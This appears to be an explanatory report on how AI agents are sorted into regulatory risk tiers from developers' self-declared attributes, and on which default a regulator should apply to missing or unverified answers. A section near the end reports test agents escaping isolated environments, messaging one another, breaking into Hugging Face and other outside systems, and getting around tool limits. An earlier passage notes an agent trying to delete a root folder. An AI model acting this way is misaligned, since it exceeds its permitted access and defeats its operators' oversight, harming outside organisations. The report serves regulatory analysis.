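# Self-declared attributes and the under-classification of risky AI agent deployments

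## What does it mean to classify an AI agent by what its developer declares?

Governments and companies that write rules for artificial intelligence often sort AI systems into risk tiers, which determine the obligations or controls that apply to each system. A low-tier system may need little more than a record that it exists, while a high-tier one may need testing, documentation and human supervision. The tier depends on facts such as the system's purpose and how much it does without asking a person. These facts often come from the company that built or uses the system, and that company pays more if the tier is high. Regulators, and platforms that host other companies' systems, therefore need to know how often this information puts systems in too low a tier. They also need a rule for when a fact is missing or nobody can check it.

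### Why rules have tiers

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a scheduling assistant should not need the same safeguards as a clinical agent, and it sorts uses into four tiers by the likely consequences of failure. According to the paper, problems arise when developers apply safeguards suited to the lowest tier to uses in the upper tiers.

*Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) describes classification as identifying observable characteristics of a system and assigning it a predefined label for each. Aiken's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Its autonomy is high because it chooses its own moves, but its impact is low because a lost game harms nobody. An AI system for missile defence has high autonomy and high impact. A regulator can use those two labels to focus on the missile defence system and leave the Go program alone.

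The best-known law of this type is the European Union's AI Act, which attaches most of its duties to "high-risk" systems. Those duties start on 2 December 2027 for recruitment and the other sensitive uses that the Act lists, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, which are pieces of software it can operate, such as a mailbox or a database. If a chatbot drafts a rejection letter, a person decides whether to send it, but an agent with access to the mailbox can send the letter itself. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, treat tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. They add that agents plan, carry out intermediate steps without approval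 for each one, and adjust to the results. Other writers define agents differently, and *The AI Agent Index* (2025) notes that no definition is widely accepted.

A tier should cover the whole deployment, meaning one agent in one setting, with its model, tools, permissions, data, purpose and human oversight. Neither the model nor the list of tools is enough on its own. Tools define which actions an agent can take, as *How are AI agents used?* (2026) explains, but its autonomy depends on how the system is configured. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a scheme for financial firms, therefore includes the institution's own configuration choices in its classification.

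Classifying an agent by what its developer declares is awkward because the developer may not know how customers will set it up, and the settings can change later. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes systems have clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and that this assumption becomes brittle for agents.

### From attribute to obligation

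Suppose a software company sells an agent that sorts job applications. The agent reads each CV, scores it against the job description, ranks the applicants and emails a rejection to everyone below a cut-off. The product page and the manual state that the agent "assists" recruiters. A supermarket chain buys it. Each morning a recruiter at the chain opens the list of proposed rejections, ticks the box that selects all 300 names and clicks "approve". Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider because it places the system on the market, and the chain is the deployer because it uses the system. The example is invented, but Nannini and colleagues include agents that screen CVs, rank candidates and draft rejection emails in their table of the most common deployments.

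Four things connect this agent to its legal duties:

- **Attribute.** A property that the rules use to assign a tier. One attribute here is human oversight, and its true value is close to none.
- **Declaration.** What the company writes about that property, in this case "assists". An attribute is self-declared when the developer or deployer supplies its value and nobody else establishes it.
- **Tiering rule.** The instruction that turns declared values into a tier. When the company applies the rule to its own product, it engages in self-classification.
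- **Obligations.** Whatever the tier requires of the company and its customers.

The tiering rule operates on the declaration, so a sound rule will still return the wrong tier if "assists" is wrong.

Filling in the declaration also takes judgment. In the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a rubric for agents that organisations build for internal use, the user rates an agent as low, medium or high on each of twelve dimensions. For data sensitivity, the medium level covers "internal or confidential" data and the high level covers "regulated or crown-jewel" data. The user has to choose between these levels for an agent that processes CVs, because employers keep CVs confidential and privacy law regulates how they handle them.

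### Which words decide the hiring agent's tier

In the EU the main attribute is intended purpose, which is the use the maker states for a product in its instructions, marketing and documentation. The European Commission's guidance on which systems count as high-risk is still a draft, published in May 2026. The Commission's *Employment*, a page for companies classifying a product, gives the draft's examples for hiring. It classifies a tool that scores and ranks CVs as high-risk, even though recruiters may override it, because they use its rankings as a primary input. A tool that emails applicants to acknowledge receipt is not high-risk, nor is one that schedules interviews or one that organises the information in CVs into a searchable database.

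Saying that an agent "assists" therefore does almost nothing to keep the software company out of the high-risk tier in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and a provider cannot reach the lower tier simply by requiring it. The verbs that describe the agent's specific tasks matter much more. "Score", "rank" and "filter" place it in the high-risk tier, while "schedule", "acknowledge" and "index" keep it out.

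Suppose the company describes its agent as software that "organises incoming applications and handles correspondence with candidates". This is true, but it makes the agent sound much like the exempt tools because it leaves out the ranking. The company might also present the agent as three separate modules, each harmless alone. The European Commission would assess linked components as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, but an authority would first have to learn that the modules were linked.

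The word "assists" matters far more in British data protection law. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), separates automated decision-making, which lacks meaningful human involvement, from decision support, in which a human decides with the software's help. Extra safeguards apply to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. A company that declares its software to be decision support is therefore claiming that those safeguards don't apply. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the test for meaningful involvement is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Rubber-stamping does not meet this test, so the supermarket's bulk approvals would fail.

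Slower reading might help less than one would hope. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people received hiring recommendations from a racially biased AI and selected the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, people selected candidates from each group at equal rates.

### The two errors and who pays for them

Under-classification means placing a system in a lower tier than its true attributes require. Over-classification means placing it in a higher one. With only two tiers there are four possible outcomes:

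| | True tier: high | True tier: low |
|---|---|---|
| **Assigned tier: high** | Correct. The hiring agent carries the duties that its ranking calls for. | **Over-classification.** A tool that only books interviews carries the same duties as the hiring agent. |
| **Assigned tier: low** | **Under-classification.** The hiring agent passes as an "assistant" and escapes those duties. | Correct. The interview scheduler carries light duties. |

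Under-classification harms job applicants most. Nobody had to test or supervise the agent they face to the high-tier standard, and they may never learn that software turned them down. The supermarket chain also takes on some risk if it bought the agent relying on its label. The provider saves money. Under the draft EU guidelines, if a listed system qualifies for an exemption, neither the provider nor the deployer has to meet the high-risk duties. The provider only has to document its assessment and register the system.

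Over-classification makes the developer do extra testing and paperwork. Customers bear some of that expense through higher prices, and people lose a useful product if the developer decides not to launch it. The regulator's inspectors also have more files to read, and a smaller share of those files describe anything dangerous.

So the developer bears much of the harm from overstating an agent's risk and rather little of the harm from understating it. That gives the developer a motive to understate the risk, though the motive isn't evidence that it does so. It also has reasons not to. For example, EU authorities can fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules, and a customer may sue.

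### Silence, honest error and false declaration

A tier can come out too low in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

A developer may leave some attributes undeclared. For example, a software company might leave blank a question about how often recruiters change the agent's ranking. Such gaps are common in what developers publish. *The AI Agent Index*, which dates from February 2025, found that only 19.4% of the systems it covered disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% reported an external safety evaluation. These figures cover only public disclosure, and a regulator with the power to demand answers might get more.

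In an honest error, the person who fills in the box believes the answer is correct. The software company may think that recruiters read each file. The ICO found something close to this when it gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* reports that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions. According to DLA Piper's summary, most of these employers thought they were using decision support. The employers had volunteered to discuss their hiring with the regulator, and the exercise was not an audit, so it shows that some employers make this mistake but not how common it is among employers in general.

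People also make this mistake when they have nothing to gain from it. In Aiken's 2021 survey experiment, more than 360 respondents made over 1,800 classifications of real AI systems from short descriptions. They labelled a system's impact accurately and consistently, but struggled with its autonomy. They did better when the autonomy levels had descriptive names ("action", "decision", "perception") than when the levels were called "high", "medium" and "low", so better forms can evidently prevent some honest errors.

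The third way is false declaration. The software company knows from its usage logs that customers approve rejections in bulk, but it writes on the form that a recruiter reviews every one. An honest but mistaken company might write the same sentence. The two cases differ only in what the company knows, which a regulator cannot see from the form.

### Permissive and precautionary defaults

A default rule specifies which value the regulator uses when it has no reliable one. When a field is blank, the default supplies the value that the tiering rule needs. It does not correct a wrong answer that the regulator accepts, whether the answer is a mistake or a lie. A regulator can also apply the default to unverified answers, for example by disregarding "a recruiter reviews every rejection" until the company produces evidence. Whoever examines that evidence must still catch any wrong answer.

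Under a permissive default, the regulator assumes the low-risk value for any attribute that is missing or unverified. If the developer of the hiring agent leaves the box about oversight empty, the regulator assumes that a recruiter reviews each rejection. Under a precautionary default, the regulator assumes the high-risk value, which in this case is that the agent rejects people on its own. Under a rebuttable presumption, the hiring agent starts in the high tier and stays there unless its developer shows that it belongs lower. If the scheme gives weight to oversight, the developer could do this with logs in which recruiters regularly overturn the agent's rankings.

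Under the draft EU guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would deem its intended purpose to include them. DLA Piper (2026) reads this as an effective presumption of high-risk purpose and warns that it may be hard to avoid, since excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service may not be enough. If the supermarket chain had built its hiring agent on a general office assistant, sold for every kind of task in documents that never mention recruitment, the Commission would deem the assistant's intended purpose to include hiring because the vendor had not excluded it.

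## Which attributes of an AI agent can an outsider check?

An outsider can verify only a few attributes of an AI agent, so it matters more what the default rule is. Some of the attributes that determine the tier are settings the customer chooses after buying the product. Others describe what people do while the agent runs.

The supermarket chain's hiring agent has attributes of both kinds. Anyone can read the product page, and a regulator with a trial account could confirm that the agent can send email and has an approval screen. The trial account would not reveal the recruiter's bulk approvals. The software company might not know about them either, unless it collects and reads usage logs.

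### Nine attributes seen from outside

The table covers nine attributes that tiering schemes use or that have mattered in recent incidents. An outsider here means a regulator, platform or customer with no access to the deployer's systems.

| Attribute | Who knows its value | What an outsider can see | How it can change after classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | The developer knows the intended use, and each customer knows the actual one | Marketing, manuals and terms of service | A customer finds a new use for the agent or rewrites its instructions |
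| **Autonomy** | The deployer, who chooses what starts the agent and when it must ask | The settings on offer, but not a customer's choice | Someone switches off an approval step |
| **Tools and permissions** | The deployer and whoever runs the connected systems | The tools that the product supports | The deployer connects another tool, or the agent gets around a limit |
| **Data sensitivity** | The deployer, if it knows what its files contain | Very little | An employee saves confidential files in a folder that the agent can read |
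| **Memory** | The developer knows what the agent can store, and the deployer knows whether storage is on | Documentation, and tests on a trial account | Stored information builds up, or an update adds memory |
| **Reversibility of actions** | The owner of the system on which the agent acts | The type of action (nobody can unsend a rejection email) | An agent that drafted emails gains permission to send them |
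| **Human oversight** | The reviewers, and their managers if they study the logs | That an approval screen exists, but not whether anyone reads it | Reviewers pay less attention as the workload grows |
| **Isolation from the internet** | Sometimes nobody, until someone tests it | The operator's description | Someone misconfigures a network, or an agent finds a flaw |
| **Number of copies** | The deployer and the company that hosts the model | Little, unless the agents identify themselves | The deployer starts more copies |

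Autonomy is especially hard to determine because one product can operate at several levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It graded autonomy from level 1, where the user directs every action, to level 5, where the user only watches. A single chat product could run at level 1 in ordinary conversation and at levels 3 to 5 in its "deep research" mode. On platforms where businesses build their own agents, a person designing an agent works closely with it, at level 1 or 2. Once the agent is live, a new email can trigger it, and it often runs at levels 3 to 5 with nobody involved.

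HubSpot's Breeze platform requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval. A vendor could truthfully declare the default while many customers ran the agent at the top of the scale. According to Staufer and colleagues, neither the vendor nor the business customer fully controls or sees what the other contributes to the finished agent.

A list of tools is easier to check because it is usually in a configuration file, but it shows only what the developer meant the agent to reach. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models got around limits on a web-fetching tool, and others in which they reached data that should have required a token or payment. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but a form listing those tools and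 limits would have understated what the models could reach.

The number of copies is even harder to establish. A website could in principle count the agents that visit it, but only seven of the 30 agents in the index publish stable identifiers that a website can verify. Six present themselves as ordinary browser traffic.

### Twelve scores and one veto

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, published in July 2026, turns attributes like these into a tier. Its twelve dimensions run from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and cover four things about an agent:

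- **How freely it acts:** autonomy; decision scope, from a single task to the whole enterprise; and temporal coupling, which is low for isolated actions and high for continuous loops in which errors can compound.
- **What it can do:** action authority, from read-only to executing full transactions; system reach, from one internal system to third-party systems; control authority, which is high if the agent directs fleets of other agents; and reversibility.
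- **How many people it can harm:** blast radius, from a single user to the public.
- **What information it handles:** data sensitivity; persistence, meaning memory; aggregation risk, which is harm from information that accumulates; and data egress paths, the routes by which data can leave.

A single score of 3 puts the agent in the high tier (tier 3), as does the top level on a separate five-level autonomy scale. An agent is in the low tier only if it scores 1 on everything. This rule exists because an average can hide one serious risk. In one of the framework's worked examples, a decision support tool averages 1.42, below the 1.5 that would otherwise mark medium risk, but it is in the high tier because it handles regulated data.

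The rule offers some protection against understated attributes. The framework's example of an autonomous agent scores 3 on four dimensions and has the top autonomy level, so a user would have to understate all five values to avoid the high tier. The decision support tool has less protection, because it drops to the medium tier if its user describes the data as "confidential" instead of "regulated".

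Nobody checks the scores, and the framework lists subjective scoring among its limitations. Its own examples show how easily a score can be too low. It defines transaction agents as systems that can execute financial or commercial actions, but gives them a 1 for action authority, the level for "read-only or advisory" systems. Full authority to execute transactions scores a 3, which would have moved these agents from the medium tier to the high one. The scores are illustrative, and the framework says that extra features could easily raise the tier. Still, the people who wrote the rubric chose these scores, and a first-time user will probably do no better.

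ARC also describes an agent at one moment. Users should score the agent again whenever its capabilities, tools or setting change, so somebody has to notice the change.

### How one number moves an agent two tiers

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a formula for agents at financial institutions. It produces a risk score, R:

R = 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tool score

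Impact runs from 1 to 10 and measures the greatest harm a wrong output could do. Autonomy runs from 1 to 5. Each tool adds 0.5 points to the tool score if it can read internal data, 1 if it can read external data, 2.5 if it can make reversible changes and 5 if it can make irreversible ones. The tool score cannot exceed 20, so the highest possible R is 38. Scores of 28.5 or more fall in tier 1, which is the strictest tier here, the reverse of the TrustX numbering. Scores below 15.2 fall in tier 3.

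An agent with impact 10 and autonomy 5 is in tier 1 whatever its tools, because 0.6 × 10 × 5 is already 30. The picture changes as the declared autonomy falls. The table keeps impact at 10 and the tool score at its cap of 20:

| Declared autonomy | What it means | R | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nobody reviews individual actions | 38 | 1 |
| 4 | People see only the exceptions | 32 | 1 |
| 3 | A person reviews the logs daily | 26 | 2 |
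| 2 | A person can step in before a time limit | 20 | 2 |
| 1 | A person approves every action | 14 | 3 |

The last row gives the highest score any agent can reach with autonomy 1. A company that declares "a person approves every action" therefore gets the loosest tier for any agent, including one that trades securities or refuses loans. This declaration may mean little, as the supermarket's hiring agent shows. The recruiter's bulk click explicitly approves every action, which fits level 1, but no human reviews individual actions, which is the definition of level 5.

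Smaller errors can also change an agent's tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj illustrate the scheme with an invented inventory of 17 agents, four of them in tier 1. Three of those four would fall to tier 2 if someone understated their autonomy by one level. One of the three is a credit decision engine with impact 10, autonomy 5 and a tool score of 9.5. It scores 33.8, but would score 27.8 at autonomy 4. Those two levels differ only in whether unusual cases go to a person.

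The cap on tools is reasonable, because a simple sum would have ranked one agent with 60 tools that only read internal data close to the most dangerous agents in the inventory. With the cap, it scores 9.2 and stays in tier 3. But the cap also limits tools to 8 of the 38 points, even though the tool list is the easiest input to verify. In the proposed system, software collects the list automatically by scanning each agent's configuration files, although somebody has to assign each tool's severity. The other 30 points depend on impact and autonomy. The head of the business line sets the impact score and the chief risk officer countersigns it, and both work for the firm.

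Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that an agent's purpose can shift when someone edits its instructions, and that its test results can become outdated when an outside supplier updates the underlying model. Their system repeats its scan after every change to the configuration files and also on a schedule. Such a scan would detect a new tool, but it could not show whether a reviewer reads anything before clicking "approve".

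### What developers publish

Staufer and colleagues tried to use public documents to fill in 45 fields for each of 30 agents, or 1,350 fields in total. They found no information for 227 fields, about 17%. Gaps were much more common in the fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 (56%) were empty. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 agents there was no information about third-party testing. Only four agents had safety documentation that covered the agent itself and not just the model inside it.

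A tier could depend on several of the missing facts. Developers documented some form of isolation, such as a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), for only nine agents. Twelve agents offered no way to monitor usage, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. Four could act on their own but had no documented way to stop them. Platforms for building business agents, the group closest to the hiring agent, had 66% of their safety fields empty, compared with 44% for chat products.

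An agent may have a safeguard even if its field in the index is empty. The index uses "None found" where its researchers found no public information about a feature and "None" where they confirmed its absence. Some of the 21 agents without documented isolation may well have it. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded at all, and the researchers received substantive comments on just four agents.

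The researchers did not test how the agents behaved, so even the completed fields in the index mostly contain developers' unverified statements about their own products. The index also leaves out specialised agents and those that companies build for internal use, which may be documented better or worse.

### What developers look at first

Silence may partly reflect what developers pay attention to. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM. Each ranked five risks relevant to their own agent and explained the order. Their reasons were mostly about whether the product would work and whether people would use it. Fourteen prioritized risks that would make the agent worse at its task, 13 prioritized risks that would put users off, and 12 prioritized failures after launch. Eleven considered legal compliance, and nine considered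 clients' concerns or current business goals. Wider harms, such as lost jobs and damage to users' privacy, ranked lower.

A risk tier depends heavily on harm to people outside the company, so a developer with these priorities may fill in the form without having thought much about the answers. The developer may also lack the information needed to answer. Fifteen of the 35 developers said they had limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or fell outside what they saw as their job. Several teams had each built part of one developer's agent, so it was hard to say who was responsible when an action failed. Nine said that agents were too new for their organisation to have established practices or expertise. Developers also lacked reliable ways to test whether their safeguards worked. In one case, the security team caught an agent trying to find and delete the root folder,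 which holds everything else on a computer.

The study makes honest error look likely, but it does not show how often such errors happen, because Lee and colleagues did not compare the developers' accounts with the products. All the participants worked for one company and had already tried to reduce the risks of their agents, so developers elsewhere may know less.

### Wrong about their own systems

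In July and August 2026, three organisations reported that AI agents they were testing had reached real outside systems. The tests measured how well the agents could hack with some safeguards switched off. These reports are unusually clear evidence about self-declared attributes, because each describes what the operator had assumed and what was true.

Agents that OpenAI was testing found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, and in July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This happened in a test environment that OpenAI (2026) described as "highly isolated", with network access only for installing software packages from an internal store. In many of the environments involved, the agents were also supposed to work separately.

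OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know that the message board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. If a regulator had asked the leaders handling the incident in early July whether the agents could communicate with one another, they could have said no in good faith while colleagues knew otherwise.

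Anthropic made the simpler mistake of telling its models that they had no internet access when the connection was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with the outside partner whose test environment it was using. Neither company knew about the mistake until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July, after OpenAI's disclosure. The review found that models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations across six runs, the earliest in April. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed. A later, much larger search brought the number of incidents to four, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

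These counts cover only intrusions, so they leave out tests that ran with an open connection that no model misused. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It also reported other misconfigurations in its own sandboxes, none of which led to a breach outside them. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

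The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download the tools they needed, but it misjudged the risk. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, though AISI found no resulting harm. A form recording "internet access: yes" would have been accurate throughout, but the risk tier could still have been too low because internet access had become more dangerous.

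These tests were unusual, and Anthropic considers the behaviour in its own incidents unlikely in ordinary use, but the operators' errors were much more ordinary. One company misunderstood a supplier, another failed to pass a warning to the right people, and a public body left an old decision in place. Three cases are too few to establish how common such errors are. But all three organisations employ AI security specialists, and a supermarket chain that buys a hiring agent is less likely to spot the same mistakes.

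### A different label for investors

Companies sometimes have a reason to overstate an agent's autonomy rather than understate it. In *Agent Washing*, Chandrasekhar, Pedersen and Rodel, partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, warn companies about overstating the autonomy of their products to investors. Their examples include scripted automation sold as an "agent" and a process that relies on human approval presented as fully autonomous. Such overstatement is easy because people use the word "agent" for anything from a chatbot that makes one call to another program to a system that plans and acts across a whole company. *Agent Washing* also applies the term to companies that play down the risks of agents they do use. The memo is legal advice and does not estimate how common either practice is.

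A company may therefore describe the same product in two ways. The maker of the hiring agent could tell a regulator that the agent "assists" recruiters and tell investors that it "handles" recruitment. Chandrasekhar and colleagues note that "assists with analysis" is vague, while "handles onboarding" is specific enough for outsiders to compare with what the product does. The investor version is easier to test but not necessarily more accurate. A regulator that took its autonomy values from investor presentations would put some scripted tools in too high a tier.

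## What should a regulator assume when an attribute is missing or unverified?

A regulator has to put every agent in some tier, including one whose developer left attributes blank or gave answers that nobody can check. The best assumption depends on how likely the agent is to be risky and how much harm would come from placing it in too low or too high a tier. It also depends on how developers respond, since they may change which attributes they leave blank once they know how the regulator treats blanks.

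### How likely is likely enough?

Let U be the cost of under-classifying one agent, O the cost of over-classifying one, and p the probability that the agent belongs in the high tier. If the regulator chooses the low tier, it is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × U. If it chooses the high tier, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × O. The high tier is the cheaper choice when p × U is greater than (1 − p) × O, which rearranges to:

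p > O / (O + U)

Suppose that leaving a risky agent in the low tier does 20 times as much damage as putting a safe agent through needless tests. With U = 20 and O = 1, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The regulator should choose the high tier for an agent with a 5% chance of being risky, even though 19 out of 20 such agents are safe.

The threshold depends only on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If both are equally bad, it is 50%. It falls to 33% if under-classification is twice as bad as over-classification, and to about 1% if it is 100 times as bad.

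U is easy to overstate because it covers only the harm that the high tier's duties would have prevented. If testing and supervision stop half of the damage, U falls from 20 to 10 and the threshold rises to 9.1%. O is just as easy to understate because it includes what people lose when a developer abandons a useful product because of the paperwork.

The regulator also needs a value for p. The share of all agents that are risky would be a fair estimate if developers left boxes blank at random, but they probably don't.

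### What a declaration is worth

Imagine 1,000 agents, of which 100 are risky. The form has one box, where a developer can declare the agent "safe" or write nothing. Of the 900 developers with safe agents, 80% declare "safe" and the other 180 leave the box blank. The value of these declarations depends on what the developers of the risky agents do:

| Share of risky agents declared "safe" | Agents declared "safe" | Agents with a blank box |
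|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 730, of which 10 are risky (1.4%) | 270, of which 90 are risky (33%) |
| **50%** | 770, of which 50 are risky (6.5%) | 230, of which 50 are risky (22%) |
| **95%** | 815, of which 95 are risky (12%) | 185, of which 5 are risky (2.7%) |

With a threshold of 4.8%, the regulator in the first row should trust the declarations and treat a blank as high-risk. In the second row, it can't trust the declarations alone, because 6.5% is over the threshold. The arithmetic is the same whether the developers who wrongly declared "safe" were lying or mistaken.

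The next table adds up the cost of all the mistakes under three rules, again with U = 20 and O = 1:

| Share of risky agents declared "safe" | All agents in the low tier | Only blanks in the high tier | All agents in the high tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 2,000 | 380 | 900 |
| **50%** | 2,000 | 1,180 | 900 |
| **95%** | 2,000 | 2,080 | 900 |

The first rule is permissive about both blanks and unverified declarations. Its loss is always 2,000 because every risky agent ends up in the low tier. The second rule is precautionary about blanks only. It has the lowest loss of the three when developers declare fewer than 36% of risky agents safe, and a lower loss than the first rule until that share reaches 91%.

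The regulator can't tell from the forms which row applies. It would receive 730 declarations in the first case and 770 in the second. To find out which case it was in, it would have to check a sample of the declared agents.

### Why developers with good news speak up

In the first row, two-thirds of the agents with blank boxes are safe. If the regulator treats blanks as high-risk, the developers of these safe agents would benefit from filling in the box, and many should do so once they know the rule.

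*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) works out this reasoning for sellers and buyers. In one example, a seller has closed boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and may state a minimum or stay silent, but cannot lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller foresees this, so he discloses the true number.

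The result holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, similarly concluded that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product.

A regulator with a precautionary default treats a missing attribute much as these buyers treat an unlabelled box. Every developer who can easily prove that an agent belongs in the low tier will do so, which leaves the risky agents in the high tier. Under a permissive default, the regulator is like a buyer who pays for 100 apples whenever the label is missing, so the seller has no reason to print one.

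Grossman also considered sellers who make a claim but refuse to guarantee it. Buyers would assume that such a seller is lying and would respond as if the seller had said nothing. By the same logic, a regulator should apply its default to unverified answers as well as blank ones, at least when a developer could easily have supplied proof.

### Where the reasoning fails

The apple seller knows the number of apples, can state it for free and cannot get away with a false label. At least one of these conditions often does not hold for developers of AI agents.

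Some claims are too vague to verify. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", where it is unclear what "best" means. The claim that a hiring agent "assists" recruiters is also too vague, so the developer of a risky agent can make it as easily as anyone else.

A seller can sometimes get around this by guaranteeing a result that buyers can observe. Buyers can't easily verify how well a car was built, for example, but they can see whether it breaks down. Since bad cars break down more often, a warranty against breakdowns can replace a claim about quality. An agent's vendor could similarly promise compensation if the agent sends an email that nobody approved. But this works only if somebody notices the failure, and the two organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered during testing had not noticed.

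Proving an attribute can also be impractical or too expensive. In Grossman's example, a doctor might need to give a patient four years of medical training to explain a contribution to ulcer research. If meeting the high tier's duties costs a developer €20,000 and proving that the agent doesn't need them costs €30,000, the developer will accept the high tier and leave the attribute blank, which suggests only that proof is expensive.

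Finally, the developer may not know the answer, for example because it collects no usage logs. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces a good result but stays silent about a bad one, so a seller with a bad result looks just like one who learned nothing.

Suppose, for example, that a regulator oversees 100 agents, half of them risky, and that tests give no clear result for 20 agents, ten safe and ten risky. The developers of the 40 agents that tested safe announce their results, and the other developers stay silent. Of the 60 agents whose developers are silent, 50 (83%) are risky. Silence is still evidence of risk, but the regulator can no longer conclude that every silent developer is hiding a bad result.

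Some developers might prefer not to know. Wagner (2004) argues that when the stakes are high, companies resist producing information that could incriminate them and spend money to discredit public research into the harm they may cause.

A precautionary default gives developers a reason to test their agents, because an untested agent starts in the high tier and a good result can move it to the low tier. If the developer hides a bad result, the agent stays in the high tier, where it belongs. Under a permissive default, an untested agent is already in the low tier, so a test can only raise its tier. The developer still has to pay for the test, so a precautionary default will do little to encourage testing when it is expensive.

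### Do people distrust silence enough?

The apple seller discloses the truth because buyers assume the worst. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested in a laboratory whether people make this assumption. In their game, a sender chose whether to disclose private information, and a receiver then decided how to act. The researchers also asked the players about their beliefs, including what senders expected receivers to do.

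Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, partly because they expected to benefit from withholding it. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence when they had no repeated feedback on their decisions.

Suppose a sender sees a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and wants the receiver to guess high. If senders hide only the 1s and 2s, the hidden numbers average 1.5. A trusting receiver who guesses 3, the middle of the range, when no number is disclosed will be 1.5 too high on average, and every sender who hid a number gains.

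The players in this experiment were not inspectors, who may be more suspicious because they read forms all day. But inspectors also get little feedback, because an under-classified agent may run for years before anyone discovers its true tier. A written default would help because inspectors would no longer have to decide how suspicious to be of each blank.

### Defaults that make people talk

The regulator can also choose a default because developers will dislike it, rather than because it is likely to be correct. *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) explains that courts use default rules to fill gaps in contracts. A penalty default fills the gap in a way that at least one party doesn't want, which gives the parties a reason to reveal information and agree on something else. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the concept, and according to Boardman,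 major scholars have argued over which rules, if any, qualify.

Ayres and Gertner's main example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill was losing money while it waited for a new crankshaft, and the shipper delivered the part late. The miller sued for the lost profits, but the court ruled that a shipper owes such damages only if it knew about the special circumstances. A customer who could lose an unusually large amount therefore has to say so in advance, and the shipper can then charge more or take extra care.

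In *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, Karkkainen (2006) applies the idea to environmental law, arguing that a harsh rule with an approved way out can make companies reveal what they know and investigate what they don't. This gives regulators a reason to use a precautionary default even when a blank is weak evidence of risk. If only 2% of the agents with blank boxes were risky, the threshold rule would put every agent with a blank box in the low tier. A regulator might still announce that blanks count as high-risk, because most developers of safe agents would then fill in the box. Those who didn't would have their agents regulated as high-risk.

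Karkkainen's leading example is Proposition 65, which California's voters adopted in 1986. Businesses must warn people whom they expose to listed chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm, unless they can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. For carcinogens, this generally means no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. A business that fails to warn faces penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and private citizens can sue. By contrast, chemical regulation usually allows a release unless a rule forbids it, which gives companies a reason to keep quiet about toxicity.

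A California state agency can publish an exposure level that it accepts as safe, and any business that stays below it has no duty to warn. Companies wanted these levels and helped the agency set them. California established nearly 300, much faster and more cheaply than regulators usually manage, and Karkkainen credits this largely to industry's cooperation.

The effect on pollution is less certain. David Roe, who co-wrote the law, credits it with an 85% fall in California's air emissions of carcinogens between 1988 and 1997, compared with a 50% fall nationally. But conventional regulation and changing attitudes in industry may explain part of the difference.

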